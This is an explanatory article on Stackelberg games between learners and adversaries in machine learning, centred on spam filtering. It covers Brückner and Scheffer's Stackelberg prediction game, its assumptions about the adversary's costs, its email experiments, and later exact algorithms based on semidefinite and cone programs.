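# Stackelberg Games Between Learners and Adversaries, and the Assumption That Costs and Actions Are Known

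## What is a Stackelberg game between a learner and an adversary, and what must each side know?

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to an action, and the other, the follower, observes it before choosing its own. The leader therefore chooses with the follower's reaction in mind. The game is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described markets in which one firm moves first and its rival reacts. *Vulnerability and Defence* (Iqbal, Honhaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the early American car industry, in which General Motors led and Ford and Chrysler often followed. In machine learning, the leader is usually a learner, meaning whoever trains and deploys a predictive model, and the follower is an adversary who can gain by changing the data the model receives.

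Spam filtering is the usual example. An email provider trains a filter on past messages and deploys it, and spam senders then experiment with the filter and rewrite their messages to get past it. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) describes senders who design message templates to score low on current filters and pass them to botnets, networks of hijacked computers that turn the templates into individual emails. Credit card fraudsters similarly adjust the sums they charge and the kinds of business where they charge them to avoid setting off the card company's alarms. In both cases, the test data (the data the model is used on) stop following the distribution of the training data. Most learning algorithms assume that the two distributions are identical, so a filter's performance on last year's mail may be a poor guide to its performance once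 senders have reacted to it.

Even a simple attack can do real damage to a spam filter that makes no allowance for it. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested a naive Bayes filter, a simple and common type that treats each feature of a message as separate evidence. The attacker could only add to spam messages one word that is common in legitimate mail. Accuracy fell from 0.886 to 0.761, and the share of spam that the filter missed rose from 0.19 to 0.50. That share varied widely over 100 random splits of the data (standard deviation 0.25), so the size of the effect is uncertain.

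Adding a word to a finished message is an evasion attack, in which the adversary changes the inputs to a model that already exists. In a poisoning attack, the adversary corrupts the learner's training data. Evasion fits the leader-follower order more naturally because the follower observes the finished model. A poisoner acts before the model exists, so the learner has to commit to something earlier, such as a training procedure. Strategic classification has the same leader-follower structure, but the followers are self-interested people, not necessarily malicious, who alter their features to get a favourable decision. For example, a loan applicant might pay off a credit card the day before applying because the lender's scoring rule rewards a low balance.

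### Actions, costs and best responses

Each player has an action space, the set of moves open to it. For a learner with a linear filter, the action space is every possible assignment of weights to words. For the adversary it is the set of data manipulations that it can carry out. Each player also has a cost function, which it tries to minimise. Write w for the learner's model, a for the adversary's manipulation, L(w, a) for the learner's cost and C(w, a) for the adversary's. The adversary's cost usually has two parts:

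C(w, a) = loss from the model's predictions on the changed data + expense of changing the data

A spam sender's loss is high when the filter catches the message. The sender's expense includes the work of rewriting the message and, as Brückner and Scheffer point out, the resulting distortion, since a heavily disguised sales pitch may no longer sell anything. The learner's cost function has its own weights, because blocking a legitimate message can be business-critical for a provider, while a spam message that gets through adds processing and storage costs.

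A best response to w is any manipulation a that makes C(w, a) as small as possible. With that definition the leader can solve the game by backward induction, which means reasoning from the last move to the first:

1. For every model w that the learner could choose, find the adversary's best response.
2. Work out what the learner's cost L would be if the adversary responded in that way.
3. Choose the w for which this cost is lowest.

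The resulting model and the adversary's best response to it form a Stackelberg equilibrium. Each candidate model in step 3 requires solving a separate problem in step 1, so the learner faces one optimisation problem inside another. This is called bilevel optimisation, and Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg prediction game is an example.

In a zero-sum game, one player's loss is the other's gain, so the cost function C is L with its sign reversed. In a general-sum game, the players' interests conflict only in part. Brückner and Scheffer argue that many security problems are general-sum. For example, a fraudster wants to make money from stolen account details, which is not the exact opposite of the email provider's aim of catching most spam while blocking almost no legitimate mail. A learner that treats the game with such a fraudster as zero-sum often loses accuracy by preparing for attacks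 that would hurt the learner but bring the fraudster nothing.

The zero-sum assumption is convenient because the learner knows its own costs and can take the adversary's to be their negative, so it needs no further information about the adversary's motives. It still has to know what the adversary can do. For example, Brückner and Scheffer cite as worst-case design a classifier by El Ghaoui and colleagues that minimises the greatest loss that could arise if each training point moved anywhere within a box around it, and someone has to choose the size of that box.

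### A game with two moves each

A small game shows the value of committing first and the danger of doing so on false information. The provider can run a strict filter (Up) or a tolerant one (Down). The sender can disguise its messages (Left) or write them plainly (Right). Each entry gives the provider's payoff first and the sender's second, and higher is better. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Left: disguise | Right: write plainly |
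|---|---|---|
| Up: strict filter | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down: tolerant filter | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Suppose first that the provider and the sender move at the same time. Up, the strict filter, gives the provider more than Down whatever the sender does (2 rather than 1 in the left column, 4 rather than 3 in the right), so Up dominates. The sender can work this out, so it expects a strict filter and disguises its messages, and the provider gets 2. These actions form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing its action alone.

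Now suppose the provider commits first and the sender sees its choice. If the provider commits to Up, the strict filter, the sender disguises and the provider again gets 2. If it commits to Down, the tolerant filter, the sender would get 0 for disguising and 1 for writing plainly, so it writes plainly and the provider gets 3. The tolerant filter is the worse choice against any fixed behaviour of the sender, but committing to it gives the provider more because it changes that behaviour. The commitment must be binding, because once the plain messages arrive the provider would prefer to switch to the strict filter and get 4, and a sender who expected the switch would have kept disguising.

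The provider's reasoning depends on the sender's payoff of 1 for writing plainly under a tolerant filter. Suppose the true payoff is -1, perhaps because a sender who writes plainly loses its web host. If the provider plays Down, the sender now disguises its messages, because 0 is better than -1. The provider gets 1, less than the 2 it would have had by playing Up without considering commitment. The provider was right about its own costs and made no arithmetic error, but its model of the sender was wrong. The literature uses the term "misspecification" for this kind of gap between the learner's model of the adversary and the actual adversary.

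### When the adversary is indifferent

Sometimes the follower has several best responses that give the leader very different costs. The definition of the equilibrium must then specify which response the leader should expect. Under the optimistic convention, the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, which gives a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Under the pessimistic convention, it breaks them against the leader, which gives a weak Stackelberg equilibrium. Brückner and Scheffer use the pessimistic convention, so their learner minimises its cost against the worst of the adversary's optimal responses. The choice of convention makes no difference in a zero-sum game, because responses with the same cost to the adversary also have the same cost to the learner.

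Ties matter because optimal commitments tend to create them. In the small game with its original payoffs, suppose the provider applies the strict filter to a random share p of messages and announces that share. The sender's average payoff is then p from disguise and 1 - p from plain writing. When p is below one half, the sender writes plainly and the provider gets 3 + p, so the provider gains by raising p toward one half. At exactly one half, the sender is indifferent, and the provider gets 3.5 if the sender writes plainly but only 1.5 if it uses disguise.

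Under the pessimistic convention, this game has no best commitment, because for any share below one half, a slightly larger share that is still below one half is better. A Columbia University teaching text, *Lecture Note 16: Stackelberg Games*, makes the same point with an inspector who must check with a probability above one in ten to make honesty the only best response. For every such probability, a slightly lower one that is still above one in ten is better for the inspector, so a weak equilibrium does not exist.

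The tie also makes the provider's payoff sensitive to small errors about the sender. With p at one half, the sender writes plainly only if its payoff for doing so under the tolerant filter is at least 1. If that payoff is really 0.99, the sender does better with disguise, and the provider earns 1.5 instead of 3.5. If the provider chooses p = 0.4 instead, it earns 3.4 and the sender keeps writing plainly for any true payoff above two thirds. Always playing Down earns the provider 3 and works for any true payoff above zero. In this game, at least, the commitment with the highest calculated payoff leaves the least room for error about the sender.

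### Common knowledge and one-sided knowledge

Accounts of Stackelberg games often include common knowledge of the payoffs as a condition. Iqbal and colleagues, who model a contest between drones and tanks, say that in such games the players move in sequence, each player knows all earlier moves, and the payoffs are common knowledge. They add that in military settings the payoffs are often not common knowledge.

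Common knowledge is a much stronger condition than both sides knowing something. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, defines an event as common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each arrive in class knowing that the instructor will be late, but who may each think that nobody else knows. When one of them says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, although nobody has learned anything new about the instructor. The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of the idea in *Convention* (1969). His analysis concerned belief, and he later called the term "unfortunate" because nothing guarantees that what people hold in common in this way is knowledge, or even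 true. What a learner is assumed to know about an adversary's costs may also be false.

Aumann also defined common knowledge formally. Each person's information sorts the possible states of the world into groups of states that the person cannot tell apart. We start from the true state and add every state that the first person cannot distinguish from it, then every state that the second person cannot distinguish from any of those, and keep alternating until there are no new states to add. An event is common knowledge if it holds in all of these states. This is a demanding condition. Aumann's main theorem shows that if two people start from the same prior probabilities, and their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal, even if they rest on different information. A provider and a spam sender who met these conditions would have to agree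 on a message's chance of getting through.

Backward induction over two moves requires far less than an endless chain of knowledge about what the other player knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through an example from David Hume, in which two farmers could each save their harvest with the other's help. Their crops ripen at different times, so one farmer must help first and hope for help in return. She does not help, because she foresees that her neighbour will have no reason to repay her once his own corn is in. To foresee this, she needs to know the payoffs, that he is rational, and that he knows the payoffs too. Longer games require more. In a four-move game in which the players take turns to stop or continue, the first mover needs several layers of knowledge about what the other player knows about what he knows. A learner and an adversary who move once each are in the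 simpler two-move case, but the layers start to build up again if the provider expects to retrain and the senders expect to respond, round after round.

The learner and the adversary also need different knowledge in the two-move game. The adversary sees the model, so it can work out its best response if it knows its own costs and possible manipulations. For example, a sender who can test messages against a spam filter doesn't need to know what the provider wanted from the filter or how it weighs lost mail against missed spam. The learner has the harder task. It must predict how the adversary would respond to every model it considers before deploying one, including many that no adversary has ever faced, so it needs to know the adversary's costs and action space.

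Rios Insua and colleagues describe this asymmetry in sequential defend-attack games, the security version of the same structure. The attacker observes the defender's decision, so he need not know her judgements, but she must know his. They call this requirement on the defender "the CK condition", for common knowledge, and argue that it is doubtful in security because adversaries try to conceal information. The label is loose, since common knowledge in Aumann's sense requires much more than one player knowing another's costs, but the objection still holds. The standard solution can do without almost the whole hierarchy of who knows what about whom. It still requires the defender to know the attacker's costs, which a criminal has most reason to keep secret. In simultaneous play, each player must forecast a move it cannot see, so it needs to know the other's costs as well as its own.

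### Four assumptions

According to Rios Insua and colleagues, Brückner and Scheffer assume that the attacker has full information about the predictive model and that the defender has perfect information about the attacker's costs and action space. Brückner and Scheffer add that the equilibrium's optimality depends on the follower acting rationally. The small game, with its original payoffs, can show the effect of each of these four assumptions.

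1. The learner knows the adversary's costs. This covers both what the adversary gains from a wrong prediction and what each manipulation costs it, on a common scale, because the best response depends on the trade-off between the two. The payoff of -1 in place of 1 was a failure of this assumption. Adversarial risk analysis, a one-sided Bayesian method, puts a probability distribution in the place of the missing knowledge.

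2. The learner knows the adversary's possible actions. Suppose that the sender can also put its text into an image, that this is worth 2 to the sender under a tolerant filter, and that it leaves the provider with 0. A provider whose table has only two columns will commit to Down and get 0. An error about costs at least concerns a number that the learner has written down and could vary to see what happens. A missing column gives the learner nothing to vary.

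3. The adversary observes the model. A sender who cannot see which filter is running, and who reasons that a strict one always suits the provider better, will disguise its messages. The provider that has quietly installed the tolerant filter then gets 1, so in this game secrecy hurts the provider. Rios Insua and colleagues consider perfect knowledge of a system almost unheard of except among insiders, though they grant that an adversary who moves second has time to watch the system and learn about it. Brückner and Scheffer likewise have in mind a sender who probes the filter.

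4. The adversary responds optimally. In Brückner and Scheffer's model this means finding a global minimum of its cost function, a tall order for a sender who, as they say themselves, may follow heuristics drawn from past experience and experiments with the filter. Mistakes by the adversary do not always help the learner. If the sender picks the wrong column one time in four, the tolerant filter earns the provider 2.5 on average instead of 3, while the strict filter earns 2.5 instead of 2, and the advantage of the clever commitment is gone.

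## How does a learner choose a model when it knows the adversary's costs and options?

With two filters and two ways of writing a message, the provider could find its best commitment from a table. But a real filter has a weight for each of several hundred thousand words, and a sender can change any word in any message. Brückner and Scheffer use the same backward induction at that scale in the Stackelberg prediction game (SPG). According to Brückner (2012), in *Prediction Games*, whether the solution is optimal depends on the learner moving first and on the four assumptions above.

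The adversary in this game is a single "data generator" that represents every sender of email, honest or not. Brückner defends merging them by arguing that senders do not compete with one another, since each wants only to have its mail delivered. He also treats the contest as a series of separate one-shot games. He argues that spammers typically rent a botnet to send a batch of messages and want each campaign to be profitable, so they will not sacrifice one to learn about the filter for next time. This is slightly at odds with Brückner and Scheffer's picture of senders who experiment with a filter before they write for it.

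### The two cost functions

The learner starts with n past messages. Message i has a vector xᵢ, with one entry per word, and a label yᵢ, which is +1 for spam and -1 for legitimate mail. The filter is a vector of weights w. It gives message i the score w·xᵢ, the sum of the weights of the words in the message, and blocks messages with positive scores. The adversary's manipulation a replaces each xᵢ with an altered version x̂ᵢ. The labels stay the same, because a spam message is still spam after its sender rewrites it.

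Both players care about future mail, which nobody has yet. Brückner and Scheffer therefore compute the costs on the old messages, altered in the way that senders are about to alter their new ones. The learner's cost is

L(w, a) = Σᵢ uᵢ ℓ(w·x̂ᵢ, yᵢ) + (λ/2) ‖w‖²

The loss ℓ is large when an altered message's score is on the wrong side of zero. The weights uᵢ, which are positive and sum to one, let the provider count some errors more heavily than others. The last term is a regulariser that penalises large values in w, and λ sets its strength. The learner needs it because the altered sample only approximates future mail, and a filter that fits a few hundred old messages too closely will do badly on new ones.

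The adversary's cost has the two parts described earlier:

C(w, a) = Σᵢ vᵢ g(w·x̂ᵢ, yᵢ) + (ρ/2n) Σᵢ ‖x̂ᵢ - xᵢ‖²

The function g is the adversary's loss, and the weights vᵢ, which also sum to one, reflect that a blocked message may harm one sender far more than another. The cost of altering messages is the average squared distance between the old and the altered messages, multiplied by a factor ρ. Senders with a higher ρ change their messages less.

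Squared distance is a crude measure of what rewriting costs a spammer. It assigns the same cost to deleting the word "the" as to deleting the product's name, which would ruin the sales pitch. It also assigns a very low cost to small changes, so changing a hundred word entries by a tenth each costs as much as adding one whole word.

To know the adversary's costs in this model, the learner must therefore know the shape of g, a weight vᵢ for every message in its sample, and the price ρ. It must also be right that squared distance determines the sender's cost.

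### From two nested problems to one

Let B(w) be the set of the adversary's best responses to w. The learner solves

min over w of [ max over a in B(w) of L(w, a) ]

The inner maximum follows the pessimistic convention that the adversary breaks ties in the way that is worst for the learner. The formula resembles ordinary worst-case design, but Brückner points out that its maximum runs only over the actions that are best for the adversary, rather than over everything the adversary could do.

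Bilevel problems of this kind are hard in general, even when every function in them is linear. Brückner and Scheffer avoid this difficulty with a theorem that has two main conditions. The feature space must be unrestricted, meaning that every possible vector of word entries corresponds to some message. The adversary's loss g must also be convex and continuously differentiable in the score. (A convex function never curves downwards, so a search for its minimum cannot get stuck in a dip that isn't the lowest.)

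1. Fix a filter w. Each altered message x̂ᵢ appears in its own terms of C and nowhere else, so the adversary can deal with the messages one at a time.

2. The filter's score is the only thing about x̂ᵢ that affects the adversary's loss. A change at right angles to w leaves the score as it was and still costs money, so the adversary makes no such change. Its best response has the form x̂ᵢ = xᵢ + τᵢw for some number τᵢ, which means that the message moves along the weight vector.

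3. The adversary moves the message until a further step would cost as much as it saved. Setting the derivative of C to zero gives

   τᵢ = -(n vᵢ/ρ) g′(w·xᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖², yᵢ)

   where g′ is the slope of the adversary's loss. The expression in brackets contains the message's new score, w·xᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖².

4. This equation has exactly one solution for each message, because g is convex and the squared distance is strictly convex. All of the adversary's best responses therefore have the same features. Several different emails might share those features, but the filter scores them identically, so the inner maximum has nothing left to choose between and drops out.

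5. The learner can now put the new scores straight into its own cost. It chooses w and the numbers τᵢ together to minimise

   Σᵢ uᵢ ℓ(w·xᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖², yᵢ) + (λ/2) ‖w‖²

   subject to the equation for τᵢ in step 3, once for each message.

The adversary's optimisation problem has become n equations, each with its own single unknown. The follower is never indifferent between responses that the learner would score differently, so the problem that indifferent followers caused for the randomised filter in the small game does not arise. The learner needs only the scores of the altered emails, so it doesn't have to work out their text.

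Suppose a filter uses two words with weights 2 and 1, so ‖w‖² is 5. Let the cost coefficient ρ be 10 and every vᵢ be 1/n, and let the adversary's loss equal the score, so its slope is 1 everywhere. Then τᵢ is -0.1 for every message. The sender lowers the first word's entry by 0.2 and the second's by 0.1, which lowers the score by 0.5. Per message, the sender's loss falls by 0.5 at a cost of 0.25. Doubling the change would reduce the loss by 1 but also cost 1, leaving no net gain. Lowering the score by 0.5 through the second word alone would cost 1.25, so the sender spreads the change in proportion to the weights. The learner's forecast depends directly on ρ. If the true ρ is 5 but the learner believes it is 10, scores will fall by 1 when the learner has prepared for a fall of 0.5.

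The condition on the feature space allows values like the 0.8 in the example, but no email can have such a value in a filter that records only whether a word is present. Brückner therefore describes the theorem as solving a "relaxed version" of the original problem. In the relaxed version, the sender can reach any point in the space, including points that match no possible email, and is limited only by cost. So the learner does not really know the sender's action space, and has replaced it with a larger one that is easier to compute with.

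### What the adversary is assumed to want

The theorem does not specify the adversary's loss g. Brückner and Scheffer work out three choices, two of which produce existing forms of the support vector machine (SVM). An SVM is a classifier designed to place every training message on the correct side of the boundary with some margin. It uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 - yz) for a message with label y and score z, which is zero only when the score is on the correct side by at least 1.

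Under **linear loss**, g(z) = z, as in the example with two words. The sender's loss rises in proportion to the score, whether or not the message is spam. Since the slope is constant, τᵢ equals -n vᵢ/ρ and the learner has no equation to solve. If the learner uses the hinge loss and all the vᵢ are equal, spam has to clear the boundary by 1 + κ and legitimate mail only by 1 - κ, where κ = ‖w‖²/ρ. This is the SVM with uneven margins, which Li and Shawe-Taylor proposed in 2003 in work on sorting Chinese documents. As ρ goes to infinity, κ goes to zero and this becomes the ordinary SVM, which is therefore the best commitment against a sender for whom any change has infinite cost.

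In the linear model with equal weights, every message moves by the same amount in the same direction. Legitimate mail needs a smaller margin than spam because its senders are also lowering their scores, which moves their messages further from the boundary. Brückner and Scheffer explain the uneven margins differently, saying that spam varies greatly while legitimate mail stays almost unmodified. That is a sensible reason to want such margins, but in this model legitimate mail moves as much as spam does.

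With the logistic loss, g(z) = log(1 + eᶻ), the adversary's loss rises almost linearly for high scores and flattens towards zero for low ones, so a sender whose message is already getting through has little to gain from rewriting it. With the same filter and adversary's cost as in the example, a spam message with a score of 2 lowers its score by 0.41, and a legitimate message with a score of -2 lowers its score by only 0.06. Under the linear loss, both would fall by 0.5. The logistic result is much closer to how people write email. The logistic loss also satisfies the theorem's conditions, so standard software can find a solution, though only a locally optimal one.

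With a **worst-case loss**, the adversary's loss is the learner's with its sign reversed, g = -ℓ, and both players give each message the same weight. The theorem no longer applies, because g and ℓ cannot both be convex unless they are straight lines. The problem still splits by message, so the learner can look for the most damaging change to each. Brückner shows that the penalty on distance can be replaced by a limit on distance. With the hinge loss, this gives a variant of the SVM for invariances that Teo and colleagues published in 2007. Even with opposite losses, the game is zero-sum only if λ and ρ are both zero, because neither player gains from the other's penalty.

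The worst-case adversary pushes the scores of legitimate messages up, because the provider suffers when the filter blocks them. Under the linear and logistic losses, the people who write those messages push their scores down instead. When the learner chooses g before training, it is therefore assuming a motive.

Later work keeps the two-part cost and changes the loss. *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2021), for example, uses squared errors, which make the game easier to solve. In *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026), the adversary balances pulling each prediction towards its own target against keeping the features close to their original values. In this version, the learner has to know the adversary's target for every data point.

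### Tests on spam

Brückner and Scheffer tested all three versions on four collections of email, each sorted by date. The largest came from an email service provider (169,612 messages, June 2007 to April 2010). Another combined public mailing lists with messages from a spam trap (128,117 messages, 1999 to 2006), and a third held the authors' own mail, including newsletters (108,178 messages, 2005 to 2010). The last was the TREC 2007 spam corpus, a public test collection (75,496 messages from a few months of 2007).

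They set aside the 4,000 oldest messages in each collection for training. From these they drew 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages, trained every method on them, and repeated this 20 times with new draws. They then divided all the later mail into 20 consecutive blocks and scored the filters on each block by F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of blocked messages that are spam) and recall (the share of spam that the filter blocks). For each pair of methods, they ran a paired t-test on each block at the 5 per cent level and counted a significant difference as a win for the better method. Four collections with 20 blocks each give 80 comparisons per pair.

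Brückner reported the experiment again a year later, with somewhat different counts. The table gives the wins and losses of the SPG with logistic loss in both versions.

| Opponent | Brückner and Scheffer | Brückner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 69:6 | 63:5 |
| Logistic regression | 57:5 | 68:5 |
| SVM for invariances | 30:18 | 56:1 |
| Nash logistic regression | 16:14 | not included |
| SPG with worst-case loss | 48:9 | 48:9 |
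| SPG with linear loss | 23:10 | 23:10 |

The Stackelberg prediction game (SPG) clearly outperformed methods that ignore the adversary in both versions. Its results against the SVM for invariances varied much more between versions, probably because that SVM's adversary could rescale features in the earlier version but only remove them in the later one. The logistic SPG did only slightly better than Nash logistic regression, which assumes that both players move at once, and 50 of the 80 comparisons showed no significant difference. The linear SPG won 17 comparisons against the Nash method and lost 33. These results give little reason to think that the leader-follower order itself improved the filters.

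The counts also overstate the independent evidence, because the same 20 trained filters faced all 20 blocks of a collection. A method that happened to suit one collection could win many times there.

On TREC 2007, most methods performed about equally well. Brückner and Scheffer attribute this to the short collection period, which left training and test mail with nearly identical distributions. On the service provider's mail, they tried training sets of 50 to 3,200 messages, and the logistic and linear SPGs beat the ordinary methods most clearly when the sets were small. With more data, the gap narrowed and the SPGs' extra computing time grew.

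A separate calculation gives the average number of words the modelled senders would add to and delete from each message at different costs. It uses the logistic loss and holds λ fixed.

| Price ρ | Spam: added | Spam: deleted | Legitimate: added | Legitimate: deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 256 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 64 | 7.1 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 9.9 | 11.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
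| 4 | 14.6 | 17.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

The adversary's cost function neither forbids changes to legitimate mail nor penalizes them more heavily, yet the modelled senders hardly change it. Brückner and Scheffer take this as a sign that the model reflects reality, where few honest people write with spam filters in mind. This is a reasonable check, but the responses are computed, and nobody compared them with the changes that spammers actually made. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, define the same measure of added and removed words for their Nash models as the sum of all increases, or all decreases, in a message's word entries. Since the entries need not be whole numbers, 14.6 additions may be many small increases.

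In the table, the average spammer changes about 32 words per message at a price of 4 and fewer than two at a price of 1,024. A learner that knows the adversary's costs knows which row applies.

### Whether the assumed costs were right

The experiment was not designed to show which row was correct, and it could not, because no sender responded to any of the filters. The test mail already existed, and its senders had written it with other filters in mind, or none. The experiment measured how well each filter held up as email changed over months and years, and email changes for many reasons. Brückner notes, in connection with a different method, that old spam may advertise watches and later spam may advertise drugs. Such a shift can make a filter less accurate even if no spammer has tried to evade it. The tie on TREC 2007 is as consistent with such shifts as with an adversary who needs time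 to react.

Brückner and Scheffer guessed the costs. They had no prior knowledge of what individual messages were worth to either side, so they set all the weights uᵢ and vᵢ to 1/n. An honest sender's invoice therefore counted as much as one of a million identical advertisements, for both the provider and the senders. Nobody measured how much money, time or sales a spammer loses by rewriting messages.

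The cost parameter ρ was chosen, together with λ, by five-fold cross-validation on the 400 training messages: training on four fifths of them, scoring the remaining fifth, and keeping the values that did best on average. All the messages came from the same set of old mail, so cross-validation favours values of ρ that work well on messages nobody has altered in response to the new filter. It gives almost no information about how far a sender would go to get past that filter.

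Brückner and colleagues later examined this problem for their Nash models, in which the adversary has the same squared-distance cost. They trained on messages from the oldest 2,000 and tuned on messages from the next 2,000, hoping that the newer mail would already show some of the senders' changes. The value they set for the cost had almost no effect on performance on that newer mail, although it did affect performance on the test mail from later years. They concluded that the cost is hard to estimate in this application without labelled mail from after the change or some other knowledge about the senders.

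So the SPG's success at filtering does not show that its assumed costs were correct. The linear version could improve on an ordinary filter just by being stricter. With equal weights, it lowers every score in the training data by the same amount. If the filter also has a freely adjustable threshold, the result is identical to training an ordinary filter and then blocking mail at a somewhat lower score. The filters in the experiment had no such threshold, so the equivalence there is not exact. Still, the linear SPG beat the ordinary SVM by 54 to 6 and logistic regression by 48 to 6, and some of that margin may come from a stricter filter doing better on later spam.

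The comparison between the SPG's own versions comes closest to testing an assumption about the adversary. The logistic version, whose senders want their mail delivered, beat the worst-case version, whose senders want to hurt the provider, by 48 to 9. This is some evidence that the delivery motive describes email better, although the two versions also need different solution methods, which may explain part of the difference. The comparison does not test the size of ρ. For that, Brückner suggests turning to fields such as network intrusion and credit card fraud, where experts may know in detail which changes attackers are likely to make and could help build a measure of expense to replace squared distance.

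## When can that choice be computed exactly?

A learner that knows all of the adversary's costs and options may still be unable to compute its best commitment. Brückner and Scheffer's theorem simplified the adversary's side of the problem, but with the logistic loss the learner was guaranteed only a local optimum. An exact solution requires a global optimum, which is a model guaranteed to do at least as well for the learner as any other once the adversary has responded.

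### Why two levels are harder than one

Jeroslow showed in 1985 that bilevel problems are NP-hard even when every objective and constraint is linear. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in time polynomial in its size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Linear problems with a single level are easy by comparison. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, cite Jeroslow's result to explain why researchers have looked for easier special cases.

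The second level can create local minima even in a small problem. Suppose the learner picks a number w between 0 and 2, and the adversary then makes x as large as it can, subject to x ≤ w and x ≤ 2 - w. The adversary's best response is the smaller of w and 2 - w, which rises to 1 at w = 1 and then falls. If the learner's loss is x + 0.1w, the loss is 0 at w = 0 and 0.2 at w = 2, and both points are local minima. A learner that starts at w = 1.5 and always moves downhill will therefore stop at 2 and miss the better solution at 0. This example has only two cases to compare, one for each limit on x. With thirty pairs of limits that interact, there can be 2³⁰ cases, more than a billion.

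The adversary's response in this example has a kink at w = 1, where it has no derivative. Limits on manipulation often cause such kinks. Under the linear loss, the modelled spam sender lowers a word's entry from x to x - w/ρ. A word can't appear in an email fewer than zero times, so a realistic sender would stop at zero, and its response would have a kink at w = ρx. Brückner and Scheffer avoided such kinks by letting the sender choose any vector.

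### Squared losses

Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding (2020), in *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data*, studied a version of the game that the learner can solve exactly. They had in mind people who supply data in their own interest, with aims somewhere between honesty and malice. The model is linear and both players use squared errors. For each data point x, the learner wants the prediction to be the true value y, and the adversary wants it to be a target z. The adversary changes x to x̂ to minimise

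(w·x̂ - z)² + γ‖x̂ - x‖²

where γ is the price of manipulation, like ρ in the earlier model. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best response:

x̂ = x + (z - w·x) w / (γ + ‖w‖²)

The features again move along the weight vector. Multiplying both sides by w gives the prediction after manipulation:

w·x̂ = (w·x + αz) / (1 + α), where α = ‖w‖²/γ

This is a weighted average of the honest prediction w·x and the adversary's target z. Large weights in the model favour the adversary, because the same change in a feature then moves the prediction further. The learner can substitute this formula into its own cost and is left with a problem on one level:

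min over w of Σᵢ [ (w·xᵢ + αzᵢ)/(1 + α) - yᵢ ]²

Since α depends on w, this is a fractional problem, with polynomials in w above and below the line.

The problem can be solved by hand when there is one feature and one data point. Let x = 1, y = 1 and z = 0, so the learner's target prediction is 1 and the adversary's is 0. The prediction after manipulation is wγ/(γ + w²). The table uses γ = 4.

| Weight w | Feature after manipulation | Prediction | Learner's loss |
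|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| -3 | 0.31 | -0.92 | 3.70 |
| -10 | 0.04 | -0.38 | 1.92 |

A naive learner fits the unaltered data with w = 1, and the adversary lowers its prediction to 0.8. A learner that anticipates the manipulation doubles the weight to w = 2. The adversary then halves the feature, and the prediction is exactly right. Increasing the weight further lowers the prediction, because the adversary cuts the feature more than in proportion.

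The last two rows show why the fractional problem is still difficult. A learner that starts at w = -3 and moves downhill keeps making its weight more negative. Its loss falls toward 1 and never gets near 0.

The learner has to know γ and every target z, and to assume that one γ applies to every feature and that the adversary can reach any vector of real numbers. The squared loss also penalizes predictions below the target, which has an odd result in Wang, Huang and colleagues' example of health insurance customers who alter what they report about themselves to reduce their premiums. A customer with a target of 100 a month who was about to be quoted 80 would alter their report to raise the quote. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer for *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data* (2020) credited the algorithm with a provably optimal solution but listed as a main concern that the setting seemed "fairly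 narrow".

### From thirty programs to one

Bishop and colleagues solved the fractional problem by bisection. *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes this method and improves on it. The learner guesses a value q for the lowest possible loss and checks whether any model does better. If one does, q was too high, and otherwise it was too low or exactly right, so each check halves the remaining range. Each check requires solving a semidefinite program (SDP), an optimisation problem in which a matrix built from the unknowns must have no negative eigenvalues. Every local minimum of an SDP is a global one, but the work per solver iteration grows with the cube of the number of features. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the bisection needed about 30 SDPs per problem.

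An SDP can settle a question about a non-convex problem here because everything in the game is quadratic. Take the one-feature example again, but with γ = 1. The prediction is now w/(1 + w²), which is never more than 0.5, so the lowest loss is 0.25, at w = 1. To prove this without checking every weight, we can write the claim that no loss is below 0.25 as

(w - 1 - α)² - 0.25(1 + α)² ≥ 0 whenever w² - α = 0

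Now add the expression w² - α to the left-hand side. This changes nothing in the cases that matter, where the expression is zero. The sum can be rearranged as

2(w - (1 + α)/2)² + ((1 - α)/2)²

which cannot be negative for any w and α, whether or not they are related. That proves the claim. In general, the proof adds some multiple λ of the constraint, and in this example λ = 1 works. A theorem called the S-lemma guarantees that a suitable λ exists whenever the claim is true and both expressions are quadratic (with a mild condition that this game satisfies). With other losses there may be no such λ, and the learner would get only a lower bound on its loss.

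Wang and colleagues improved on this by treating the guess as an unknown. A single SDP finds the largest provable lower bound μ and its multiplier λ, and the learner recovers the optimal weights from them. They then changed coordinates to split the matrix condition into many small constraints. This gives a second-order cone program whose work per iteration grows only in proportion to the number of features.

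They report that the cone program was over 20,000 times faster than the bisection. That figure comes from one artificial dataset with 1,000 data points and 2,000 features, on which the bisection took 7,496 seconds, the single SDP 178 seconds and the cone program 0.37 seconds. It excludes the 0.41 seconds needed to prepare the cone program by a spectral decomposition (finding the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a large matrix). Including that step, the cone program was about 9,700 times faster. On a real dataset of 52,397 blog posts with 281 features, they report that it was about 1,000 times faster than the bisection.

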